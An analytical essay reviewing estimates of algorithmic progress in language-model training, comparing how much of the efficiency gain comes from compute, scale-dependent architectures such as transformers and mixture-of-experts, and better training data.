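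Software progress may not have a single rate across all abilities. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate how high a score developers could reach on six tests at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted this upper boundary to earlier models and checked it against later ones. On four of the six tests, the old boundary still described the new models, with an error below 2 percent. In mathematical reasoning, the boundary kept rising. If software had improved rapidly on every kind of task, more of the boundaries should have risen. However, a boundary close to a test's top score has little room to rise, so the stable boundaries are weaker evidence than the rising one.

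### When better software and more compute go together

All of these methods have to separate the effects of software and compute, neither of which was assigned at random. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the result of Ho and colleagues. Their formula makes software quality depend only on the date, which implies that every developer in 2023 had equally good software. In reality some developers are ahead of others, and the quality of a developer's software may affect how much compute or data it chooses to use.

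Whitfill simplifies the formula to a single term for data. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − b ln D − qt − bε,

where ε is how much better a developer's software is than the average for that date. The rate of software progress is q/b. Researchers can observe L, D and t, but not ε, so they have to fit the equation without its last term.

Suppose that, within any year, the developers with the most data also have the best software. Both advantages improve their models, but the regression accounts only for the data, so it attributes the whole improvement to data and its estimate of b is too high. Because datasets have also grown over time, the regression then attributes to data some of the improvement it should attribute to the date, and its estimate of q is too low. Both errors lower q/b, so the study understates software progress.

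The study would overstate software progress under the opposite pattern, where the developers with the worst software use the most data. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic has much better software than xAI and can release the leading model with a modest amount of data. Anthropic then has no reason to scale further, while xAI has to use far more data to keep up. This makes data look less useful than it is, so the study attributes too much of the improvement to the date. Both patterns are plausible, and Whitfill does not know which is closer to the truth.

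The error could be large in either direction. Whitfill took the real dates and dataset sizes from the study, invented software differences between developers, and set the true rate of progress at 45 percent a year. The regression's estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and software quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much Whitfill assumed developers differ, and Whitfill warns against taking them too seriously.

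Whitfill also roughly estimates the size of the error. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the software fixed give a b of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. Ho and colleagues divide by b to get the rate of progress, so they could have overstated it by a factor of nine. If this error applied to the whole rate, required compute would halve about every six years instead of every eight months, an improvement of only 12 percent a year.

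The gap between 0.37 and 0.04 is less alarming than it looks, because the two values of b come from different formulas. The experimental formula includes E, so its b describes only how fast the reducible part of the loss shrinks. Ho and colleagues mostly leave E out, so their b describes how fast the total loss falls, which is slower. By the corrected scaling law, doubling the data for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens lowers its total loss by about 3 percent. A formula with a single data term and no E would need an exponent of about 0.05 to produce the same drop. Much of the gap could therefore appear without any selection bias, and Whitfill acknowledges that the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset. The general objection still applies, but the size and even the direction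 of its effect are unknown.

Ho, reviewing the evidence for Epoch AI, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to the earlier study. He still thinks that progress of several times a year is likely, because different approaches and individual comparisons both support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Measured against the trend for OpenAI's earlier models, this improvement implies progress of two- to fivefold a year. Some of the gain comes from the newer model's ability to reason before it answers, which the models on the trend line lack.

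Agreement between approaches only partly answers Whitfill's objection, because the objection applies to almost every estimate from records of past models. The Llama calculation answers it better. It estimates k from models with the same software, so differences between developers cannot distort the slope, and then calculates b for each model separately. However, the result depends entirely on twelve models from one company. Whitfill recommends using experiments, or some event that changed developers' compute without changing their software.

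### The range of published estimates

The estimates of pretraining progress that Ho collected for Epoch AI range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year when their uncertainty intervals are included. His own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold, though he says his guess might change from day to day. Unlike most of the studies, his guess is meant to cover post-training as well. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend to it.

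Ho thinks estimates of software progress could be too high or too low. Developers tune their models to popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is, but he thinks this effect is modest because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. Estimates that miss post-training may be too low, because they leave out much of developers' recent work.

If software efficiency grew 10-fold a year, the software behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as that behind OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that changes in architecture alone could account for this, and suspects that much of the difference comes from better data and from methods whose gains grow with scale.

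### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The highest widely cited figure, 60-fold a year, comes from Aaron Scher. In late 2025, Scher tracked the least training compute needed to reach each of a series of thresholds on an index of ten tests, using models released since 2023. The weighted average of the slopes was 57-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. Scher's overall guess, which Epoch AI includes in its list, was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

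Estimates for individual thresholds varied as widely as those for the bands in the Rosetta Stone paper. One threshold gave 30,000-fold a year, partly because Grok 3 set the first record and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, so a few inefficient models don't explain the whole result. A comparison of two Alibaba models also suggests fast progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to 40-fold a year.

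Scher measured how fast the training compute needed for a capability falls once some model has it. Unlike the first developer, later developers can train on the leading model's outputs, know that the capability can be reached, and may know something about how it was done. When they train on another model's outputs, the usual count of training compute leaves out the compute the other developer used. Scher also scored reasoning models at their highest setting, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute is offset by extra inference compute each time someone uses them.

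Progress at the frontier is how much better the best models get because of better software. Measuring it requires knowing how well the old software would have done with today's compute, and nobody runs that experiment at full scale. Progress in matching earlier models with less compute is usually thought to be faster, but not necessarily everywhere. Where extra compute brings little improvement, even a small advance in software can be worth a very large multiple of compute.

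People who cite these numbers often put both kinds in one range. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, says that estimates of the yearly fall in required compute run from threefold to 60-fold. The lower figure describes pretraining up to 2023, and the upper one describes catching up since then, with post-training included. If a capability first takes 10^26 FLOP, three years later it would take about 4 × 10^24 at the lower rate and 5 × 10^20 at the higher one. Catching up is the right thing to measure when asking how soon others can copy a dangerous capability, but extrapolating 60-fold a year over three years goes well beyond the evidence. Scher's own forecast covered only one year and used 20-fold.

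### The falling price of a given score

The price of using AI has also fallen quickly, and prices are easier to observe than training compute. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. From 2023, the price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The summary of that report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives an example of a steeper fall. It estimates that scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents just under 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

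*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline in cost, of five- to tenfold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. It measures the cost of running a whole test instead of the price per token, because recent models write many more tokens for each answer. If a model's price per token is half as high but it writes four times as many tokens, it costs twice as much to use despite its lower listed price.

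Neither figure measures the rate of software progress in training. Prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or because competition forces companies to accept lower profits. Another reason is that developers make inference cheaper by training small models for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute about tenfold takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute, so the price of reaching a given score can fall tenfold while the training compute used to reach it rises.

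*The Price of Progress* tries to remove some of these effects by looking only at models whose weights anyone can download, which many companies compete to run, and dividing out the falling price of hardware. The remaining fall in price is about threefold a year. Tadepalli's estimate is 3.22-fold, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and he treats its closeness to the pretraining estimate of Ho and colleagues as a sign that both measure the same kind of efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, cites both results alongside a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three figures are close, but Amodei's is a guess, Ho's concerns the compute needed to train a model up to 2023, and Tadepalli's concerns the cost of running models in 2024 and 2025. The adjusted price still includes savings from longer training,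 so part of its threefold fall may have come from using more training compute.

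## Why some algorithms gain more at larger scale

Records of past models show that later models needed less compute, but they don't show which inventions reduced it. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without the main design changes of the past decade. In these small models, the changes explained very little of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the gain came from two changes that became more valuable as training runs grew.

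The experiments started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained with roughly 10^15 FLOP. They reversed one design change at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Using the Adam optimiser to adjust the weights, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
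| Rotary encoding, a newer way of telling the model where each token stands | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer version of the function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler kind of normalisation (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Most of the components therefore give less than a twofold gain, and their gains overlap. The LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers replaced, needs about six times as much compute as a basic transformer to reach the same loss. Multiplying that by the separate gains from four later changes would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, it was only 7.9 times as efficient. From other papers, they estimate that the inventions they did not test add less than a further tenfold gain. On this evidence, the total efficiency gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

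### How one invention can look like many

A gain measured on small models applies to large ones only if the old and new methods improve at the same rate as compute (C) increases. Suppose instead that the old method's reducible loss (the part above an ideal predictor's loss) falls as C^−0.06, the new method's falls as C^−0.08, and the two perform equally well at 10^15 FLOP.

Raising the new method's compute from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP divides its reducible loss by 1,000^0.08, or about 1.74. To match this, the old method must increase its compute 10,000-fold, from 10^15 to 10^19 FLOP, because 10,000^0.06 is also about 1.74. The old method then needs 10 times as much compute as the new one, so the gain is 10. In general, the gain is (C/10^15)^(0.08/0.06 − 1), or (C/10^15)^(1/3), where C is the new method's compute.

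| Compute with the new method | Compute the old method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10^15 | 1 |
| 10^18 | 10^19 | 10 |
| 10^21 | 10^23 | 100 |
| 10^24 | 10^27 | 1,000 |

If nobody invents anything else and compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, the gain over the old method still rises by 61 percent a year. A researcher who assumes that every invention is worth a fixed multiple of compute will conclude that new ones keep arriving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the estimate by Ho and colleagues is mostly an artefact of this kind, because their formula attributes improvement over time to better algorithms even when developers have only scaled up an existing one.

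Gundlach and colleagues found such a difference in slope when they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. Reducible loss fell with compute C as C^−0.067 for the LSTMs and C^−0.093 for the modern transformers. At a loss of 4.4, the LSTM needed 26 times as much compute as the transformer, a much larger gap than at a loss of 5.3. With these exponents, the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

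The later design changes had no such effect. A transformer with four of them reversed had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. Changing the optimiser made little difference to the exponent either. These changes give about the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale tested, while the move from LSTMs to transformers is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its gain changes with the amount of training compute.

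### Correcting the balance between size and data

The other scale-dependent change was the correction of a mistake, when the Chinchilla rule of growing size and data about equally replaced Kaplan's rule of putting most extra compute into larger models. Gundlach and colleagues did not train models to measure the difference. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues as correct, used it to calculate the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule, and worked out how much compute the Chinchilla rule needs for the same loss. Written as formulas, Kaplan's rule is

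N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27.

As compute grows, this leaves fewer tokens per parameter. The table shows the resulting gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, so the last column repeats the calculation with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter under Kaplan's rule | Gain, original constants | Gain, corrected constants |
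|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 23 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10^24 | 0.12 | 18 | 8 |

At 10^19 FLOP the two rules nearly coincide, because the other rule's 23 tokens per parameter is close to Chinchilla's 20. At smaller scales the gain rises again, to about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP with the original constants. The improvement therefore depends on scale in a more complicated way than a change of slope would produce.

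It also helps explain why the mistake lasted two years. As *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, Kaplan's rule did developers little harm until their runs became very large, and finding the error took expensive large runs. Developers corrected the error soon after it began to matter.

### Rebuilding the gain up to 2023

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to the compute of 2023 and multiplied three gains:

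352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360.

The factor of 352 is for replacing the LSTM with a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule, and 3.7 is for switching to the Chinchilla rule. The 2.6 covers changes whose gain they treat as the same at every scale. It is about what one gets by multiplying their measured 1.33 for the later transformer changes by a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts designs, which they took from other papers. (The product of the three rounded factors is slightly above 3,360.)

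In natural logarithms, the two scale-dependent changes contribute 5.86 and 1.31 of the total gain of 8.12, or 88 percent together. Converted back from logarithms, the total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small inventions could account for the difference, but Gundlach and colleagues did not measure them.

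These totals come from the version of the paper revised in November 2026. The November 2025 preprint gave a total of 6,930-fold by 2023, with 89 percent from scale-dependent changes and a gap of only 3.2-fold. It also extended the calculation to 2025, for a total of 21,400-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives 6,930-fold. The total fell by half between versions while the share hardly changed, which suggests that the share is more reliable than the total.

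In a sensitivity test that supports the same judgement, Gundlach and colleagues kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction. The total gain ranged from 485-fold, which leaves most of the earlier estimate unexplained, to 35,860-fold, which exceeds it. In every variant, though, the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain. Using the corrected Chinchilla constants would not change the total, because they calculated the 352-fold figure by dividing the full gap between LSTMs and well-balanced transformers by the Chinchilla factor. Lowering that factor from 3.7 to about 2.4 would raise the 352-fold figure to about 540-fold.

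### Measuring from a different starting point

If gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but by 0 percent compared with ordinary "dense" transformers, which use all their parameters on every token. The second figure is zero because their advantage over dense transformers is twofold every year.

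Both figures are correct, and they describe the same models. The first measures how much further behind developers would fall each year if they still used LSTMs. Nobody is in that position, so it is a poor guide to how much current developers will gain from new methods. Progress measured against LSTMs could stay rapid long after the last useful invention.

Forecasts of software progress usually take a yearly rate measured against an old baseline and apply it to today's models. When improvements depend on scale, this can give the wrong answer even if the trend against the old baseline continues unchanged. The gain over today's methods has to be measured separately.

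### How far the experiments can be trusted

The models were tiny, with transformers of between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about half a percent. Gundlach and colleagues reply that researchers first studied many of these inventions at only slightly larger scales, and that their transformer exponent is within the range found by another recent scaling study. But Hoffmann and colleagues found a much steeper exponent, 0.154, with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens.

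The extrapolation is a greater problem. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the first version of the paper drew conclusions about 10^23. He calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The scale dependence might change with scale, and straight lines fitted to small models cannot rule that out. The sensitivity test shows how much a modest error in slope would matter, but it assumes the lines stay straight.

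The figure of 10^23 FLOP follows the average trend for notable models and is far below the largest training runs of 2024 and 2025. If the fitted lines held at the scale of those runs, the gain there would be larger than the paper's totals.

The LSTMs may not have had a fair chance, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both, tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse, and removed dropout, a standard LSTM technique, because the model did better without it. They could not run a full search over every setting at every size, and accept that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. Their own results include a precedent, since researchers long thought plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for transformers until someone found settings that removed most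 of the difference.

Both kinds of model read only 128 tokens at a time, which probably favours the LSTM. An LSTM has to store everything it has read in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can look back at each earlier token, so longer texts should widen the transformer's lead.

The experiments leave out better data and post-training, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, so their explanation covers pretraining methods and not AI progress as a whole. Ho, writing in February 2026, adds that models had improved considerably over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods cannot easily explain that improvement, but he thinks better data probably can. The experiments also do not show how the gains in loss carry over to tests of skill.

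### Other studies of the same pattern

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar view using a different method. They sorted algorithmic advances into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm in small models but improve large ones. They put layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention in the first group, and the transformer, mixture-of-experts and two more efficient forms of attention in the second.

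Published results for machine translation suggest that the transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain in compute efficiency. The base transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and did at least as well as an earlier system that used 7.7 × 10^19. Experiments with two small copies of GPT-2, the larger with about 165 million parameters, also tested several inventions. The three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one.

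That trend fits the classification, but breaking even is not yet a benefit, and two model sizes are too few to establish a curve. The translation results show that the transformer was much better at one scale, but they don't show that its lead grows with scale. FlashAttention is also an odd thing to include in the total, since it doesn't reduce the number of FLOPs. And some inventions depend on scale for reasons unrelated to the slope of a scaling curve. Multi-query attention saves memory, which hardly matters until a model is large enough to run short of it.

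Josephson (2025), one of the study's authors, guesses in the commentary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. Nearly all of these advances are the transformer and its derivatives. This conclusion and that of Gundlach and colleagues both depend mainly on that one invention, so their agreement is less impressive than it first appears.

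Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks (the "experts"), provide a partly separate test. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from this design as twofold at every scale, but several studies now suggest that it is larger and grows with compute.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group to compare mixture-of-experts models with dense ones. The mixture-of-experts models' gain in compute efficiency rose as the share of active experts fell and as compute grew. Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3 percent of its experts at a time. To check it, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts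 model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. This confirms the size of the gain well beyond the scale of the runs used to fit the formula, which used at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP. An earlier paper on the same family of models, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), found an average gain of about threefold that also increased with compute.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) give much higher figures in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They estimate that a dense model needs 20 times as much compute to match a sparse one trained with 10^20 FLOP, and more than 40 times as much past 10^25. The largest model in their experiments had 3.7 billion parameters in total, so the second figure is another long extrapolation.

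They also explain why a 2022 study found the opposite, that dense models overtake sparse ones at very large sizes. That study trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, so the larger the model, the shorter it was of data. This shortage hurts sparse models more because they need longer training to do well. When each model gets a suitable amount of data, the sparse model's lead widens. The rule used to balance size and data can therefore determine whether another invention appears to gain or lose with scale.

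*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), however, concludes that adding experts mainly changes the constants of the scaling law and leaves its exponents alone, which would make the gain closer to fixed. The direct comparisons by Tian and colleagues are better evidence, although their own company uses the design they tested. In their formula, each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain of the 3 percent model by about a quarter. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, the imagined series of mixture-of-experts models would then improve by about 16 percent a year against dense transformers, rather than the 0 percent that a fixed gain would give.

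### Gains that need both causes

When an algorithm's gains depend on scale, it is harder to separate the contributions of compute and algorithms. In the example with two power laws, suppose a developer moves from the old method at 10^15 FLOP to the new one at 10^21. Effective compute, measured against the old method, grows by a factor of 10^8. More compute alone would have increased it by a factor of 10^6, while the new method alone, used at 10^15 FLOP, would have produced no gain. The remaining factor of 100 required both the new method and the larger scale.

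Estimates based on dates credit that factor of 100 to algorithms. The Shapley method splits it between compute and the invention, so that compute gets seven of the eight factors of ten and the invention gets one. In a counterfactual comparison, the developer would have lost two factors of ten without the invention and all eight without the extra compute. None of these answers is wrong, but only the counterfactual comparison measures what would have happened if compute had not grown.

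Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* in August 2026. The analysis uses the first version of the results by Gundlach and colleagues to compare efficiency gains with and without growth in compute. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13.

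Even the 13-month figure makes progress look too steady, because almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers. Scale-independent changes gave a 2.6-fold gain, which is about 17 percent a year when spread over the six years to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* allows for more inventions and gives a guess of about 30 percent a year since 2018 for the core learning algorithm. Both figures are far below the threefold yearly improvement that Epoch AI reports for pretraining.

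### If compute stood still

This matters for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves rapidly without more chips. On the simplest reading of the evidence, past progress mostly came from running a few inventions at larger scale, so progress with fixed compute should be slow and an explosion is less likely. A commenter under the post introducing the paper, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, expects "more of an intelligence damp squib than an intelligence explosion".

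Another reader there drew the opposite lesson. Two inventions account for nearly all the gains, so future progress depends on when someone finds a third, and two cases are too few to estimate that. Forethought develops a similar argument. Each level of compute may make different inventions worthwhile, and researchers have had little time to explore those available at today's level. A period of intense automated research at 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP might find many methods that would have been useless at 10^18. If an invention's advantage grows with scale, finding it later also brings a larger immediate gain, which could be a hundredfold in large models when it would have been threefold in small ones.

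Josephson argues that a shortage of compute slows the discovery of such methods as well as training, because the largest advances are hard to recognise in small experiments. By Josephson's account, Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from small runs, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few experiments are run at full frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal a difference in slope. On that view, freezing compute at today's level would still leave researchers considerable room to find such methods, whereas freezing it at the 2017 level would not have.

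Post-training could make algorithmic progress either more or less dependent on scale. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is probably scale-dependent too, because a model has to solve some of the problems before it can learn from rewards, and small models stop improving much earlier. But nobody has published a curve of its compute-equivalent gain against training compute. Models also improved in the year to February 2026 without much larger training runs, so the slow rates measured for pretraining methods are poor forecasts of total progress if scaling stopped. They better support the narrower claim that if developers had stopped scaling in 2017, the transformer would still have cut the compute needed by perhaps a hundredfold, but its later gains of a thousandfold or more would never have appeared.

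## How much of the gain comes from data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, which may have contributed more than any of the later design changes they tested. To estimate its contribution, researchers have to separate the quantity of data from its quality. The compute count already includes quantity, because by C = 6ND, training the same model on twice as many tokens takes twice the compute. Replacing poor tokens with better ones leaves the count unchanged, so any resulting improvement looks like software progress.

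The D in the formula counts every token the model reads, including repeats. Training on 10 billion tokens four times uses the same compute as training on 40 billion different tokens, even though the model eventually learns less from repeated text. A larger collection can therefore improve a model without adding compute. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates a third property, coverage, which is whether the data contains a skill at all. A collection might include thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one. The compute count doesn't show whether that gap has been filled, either.

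### The argument for data over algorithms

In August 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that better data accounts for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Forecasters usually estimate the effect of compute and attribute the rest of the gain to algorithms. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers Millidge's argument the best case for data that he knows of.

Part of Millidge's evidence is that model designs have changed little. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. The training text, however, has gone from largely uncurated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic material aimed at the skills that tests measure. Millidge also points to the Phi models, which did well for their size after training on such material, and to the money developers spend on data. Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue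 of over $1 billion by August 2025.

This evidence doesn't measure how much compute better data saves. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Llama 2, so part of its advantage comes from the quantity of data, which the compute count already includes. Developers' spending on data shows that they value it, but they might value it for skills that no amount of ordinary web text would teach.

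One reply to Millidge is that the effect of better data depends on how progress is measured. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts that better data raises test scores, but doubts that it helps much with predicting a fixed text. Ho and colleagues based their 22,000-fold estimate on predicting fixed texts, so better data may explain little of it, even if it explains much of the progress users see. When they split the estimate, most of the gain came from learning more per token rather than per parameter, which would fit Millidge's argument. But Ho calls this weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. He also notes that some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on other models' outputs still found very fast progress.

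Gundlach and colleagues left part of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, and some readers took that part as a measure of data's contribution. Alex Fogelson, a coauthor, replied that the team does not claim that data must fill the gap, or that its results explain improvements in capability more broadly.

Comparing existing models rarely shows how much of a gain comes from data. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, does as well on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, as two model families from 2023 that used about ten times the compute. A commenter under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offered this as proof that large gains are possible without distillation or synthetic data. A reply pointed out that Gopher's training data held about 20 times as much text from books. Either better methods or the additional book text could explain Gopher's result, because DeepMind differed from the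 other developers in both.

Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Training nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The same essay's guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8. These factors multiply to exactly 600 because they were chosen to fit the total.

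Millidge proposed a better test: use a fixed amount of compute to train old and new model recipes on both old and new datasets. Millidge expected the datasets to matter more than the recipes.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published open recipe for building and training a model, and a public dataset, for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained models with combinations of the two, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include changes to the architecture, optimiser, starting weights and learning-rate schedule. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

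Loss on one fixed text would not compare the models fairly, because each dataset prepares a model better for some texts than for others. The comparison therefore used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Scores are noisier than loss, so some runs were repeated with different random starting points.

At 10^19 FLOP, six years of data improvements gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of recipe improvements gave 3.7. Patel and Han also measured the two together and found that efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year. The table converts these results into yearly and six-year figures.

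| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Product of the two | 44 | 1.88 |
| Both together, as measured | 15 | 1.57 |

If the gains are independent, the last two rows should agree. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent, and a simple model that gives each dataset and each recipe a fixed number of points explains 88 percent of the variation in scores. But the measured total is a third of the product, and only a quarter larger than the gain from data alone. Patel and Han do not explain the difference.

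The difference may arise partly because independence was tested on scores, while the gains are multiples of compute. Small models often score close to chance on multiple-choice tests, where scores rise slowly at first, so the first few points would be worth a larger multiple of compute than the next few. But this effect would have to be implausibly strong to explain the whole difference. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination and the points add, the score would have to rise about six times as steeply between 12 and 15 times the original compute as between 1 and 3.7 times.

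The newest recipe may also have gained less from the newest data than the simple model predicts. Because that shortfall would affect few of the combinations, the model could still explain most of the overall variation even if the joint gain were much smaller than predicted. The independence test used 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and had only one run per combination, too few runs to distinguish a real interaction from noise.

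Data accounts for more of the gain than recipes do, whether the joint gain is 44 or 15. If the separate gains of 12.0 from data and 3.7 from recipes multiply to 44, data's share is 66 percent on a logarithmic scale. If the joint gain is 15, data's share is 72 percent by the Shapley method, because data adds a factor of 4 even after the recipes have improved, while recipes add a factor of only 1.25 after the data has improved. However, the two separate gains should not be multiplied to estimate total progress.

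The size of the newer datasets probably had little to do with this result. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 5.8 billion tokens, which is less than OpenWebText contains. So even the oldest dataset was large enough to train on without repeating text, and the newer ones gave better results because of the text they contained.

The tests may have favoured the newer datasets, however. UltraFineWeb's makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model's performance, so they selected for something close to what the experiment measured. The gain is real for anyone who wants a model to answer questions like those in the tests, but it may be smaller on other tasks. Patel and Han warn that other benchmarks would give different numbers.

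They also think the experiment undervalues work on models, much of which makes large runs possible rather than reducing the compute that small runs need. Techniques that keep large runs from failing show almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, where the 2019 recipe trains without trouble. The experiment also leaves out the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, because its starting point, GPT-2, was already a transformer. These omissions help explain why even 1.88-fold a year is well below the threefold a year usually quoted for pretraining.

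The experiment also stops before early 2026, when pretraining loss at OpenAI began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The loss on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. More compute, better methods, or more and better code in the training data could each produce such a drop, and it is impossible to tell from the loss figures alone how much each contributed.

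### Filtering at larger scale

Patel and Han suspect that better data matters less for large models than for the small ones they trained. A small model has little room, so what it learns from useless text displaces something useful, but a large model may have room for both.

For *DataComp-LM*, the largest public comparison of datasets, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and set up a contest to choose the best training text from them. Contestants may change the data but not the training recipe, so differences in score come from the data. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments of their own, with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Their best dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6 percent of the original 240 trillion.

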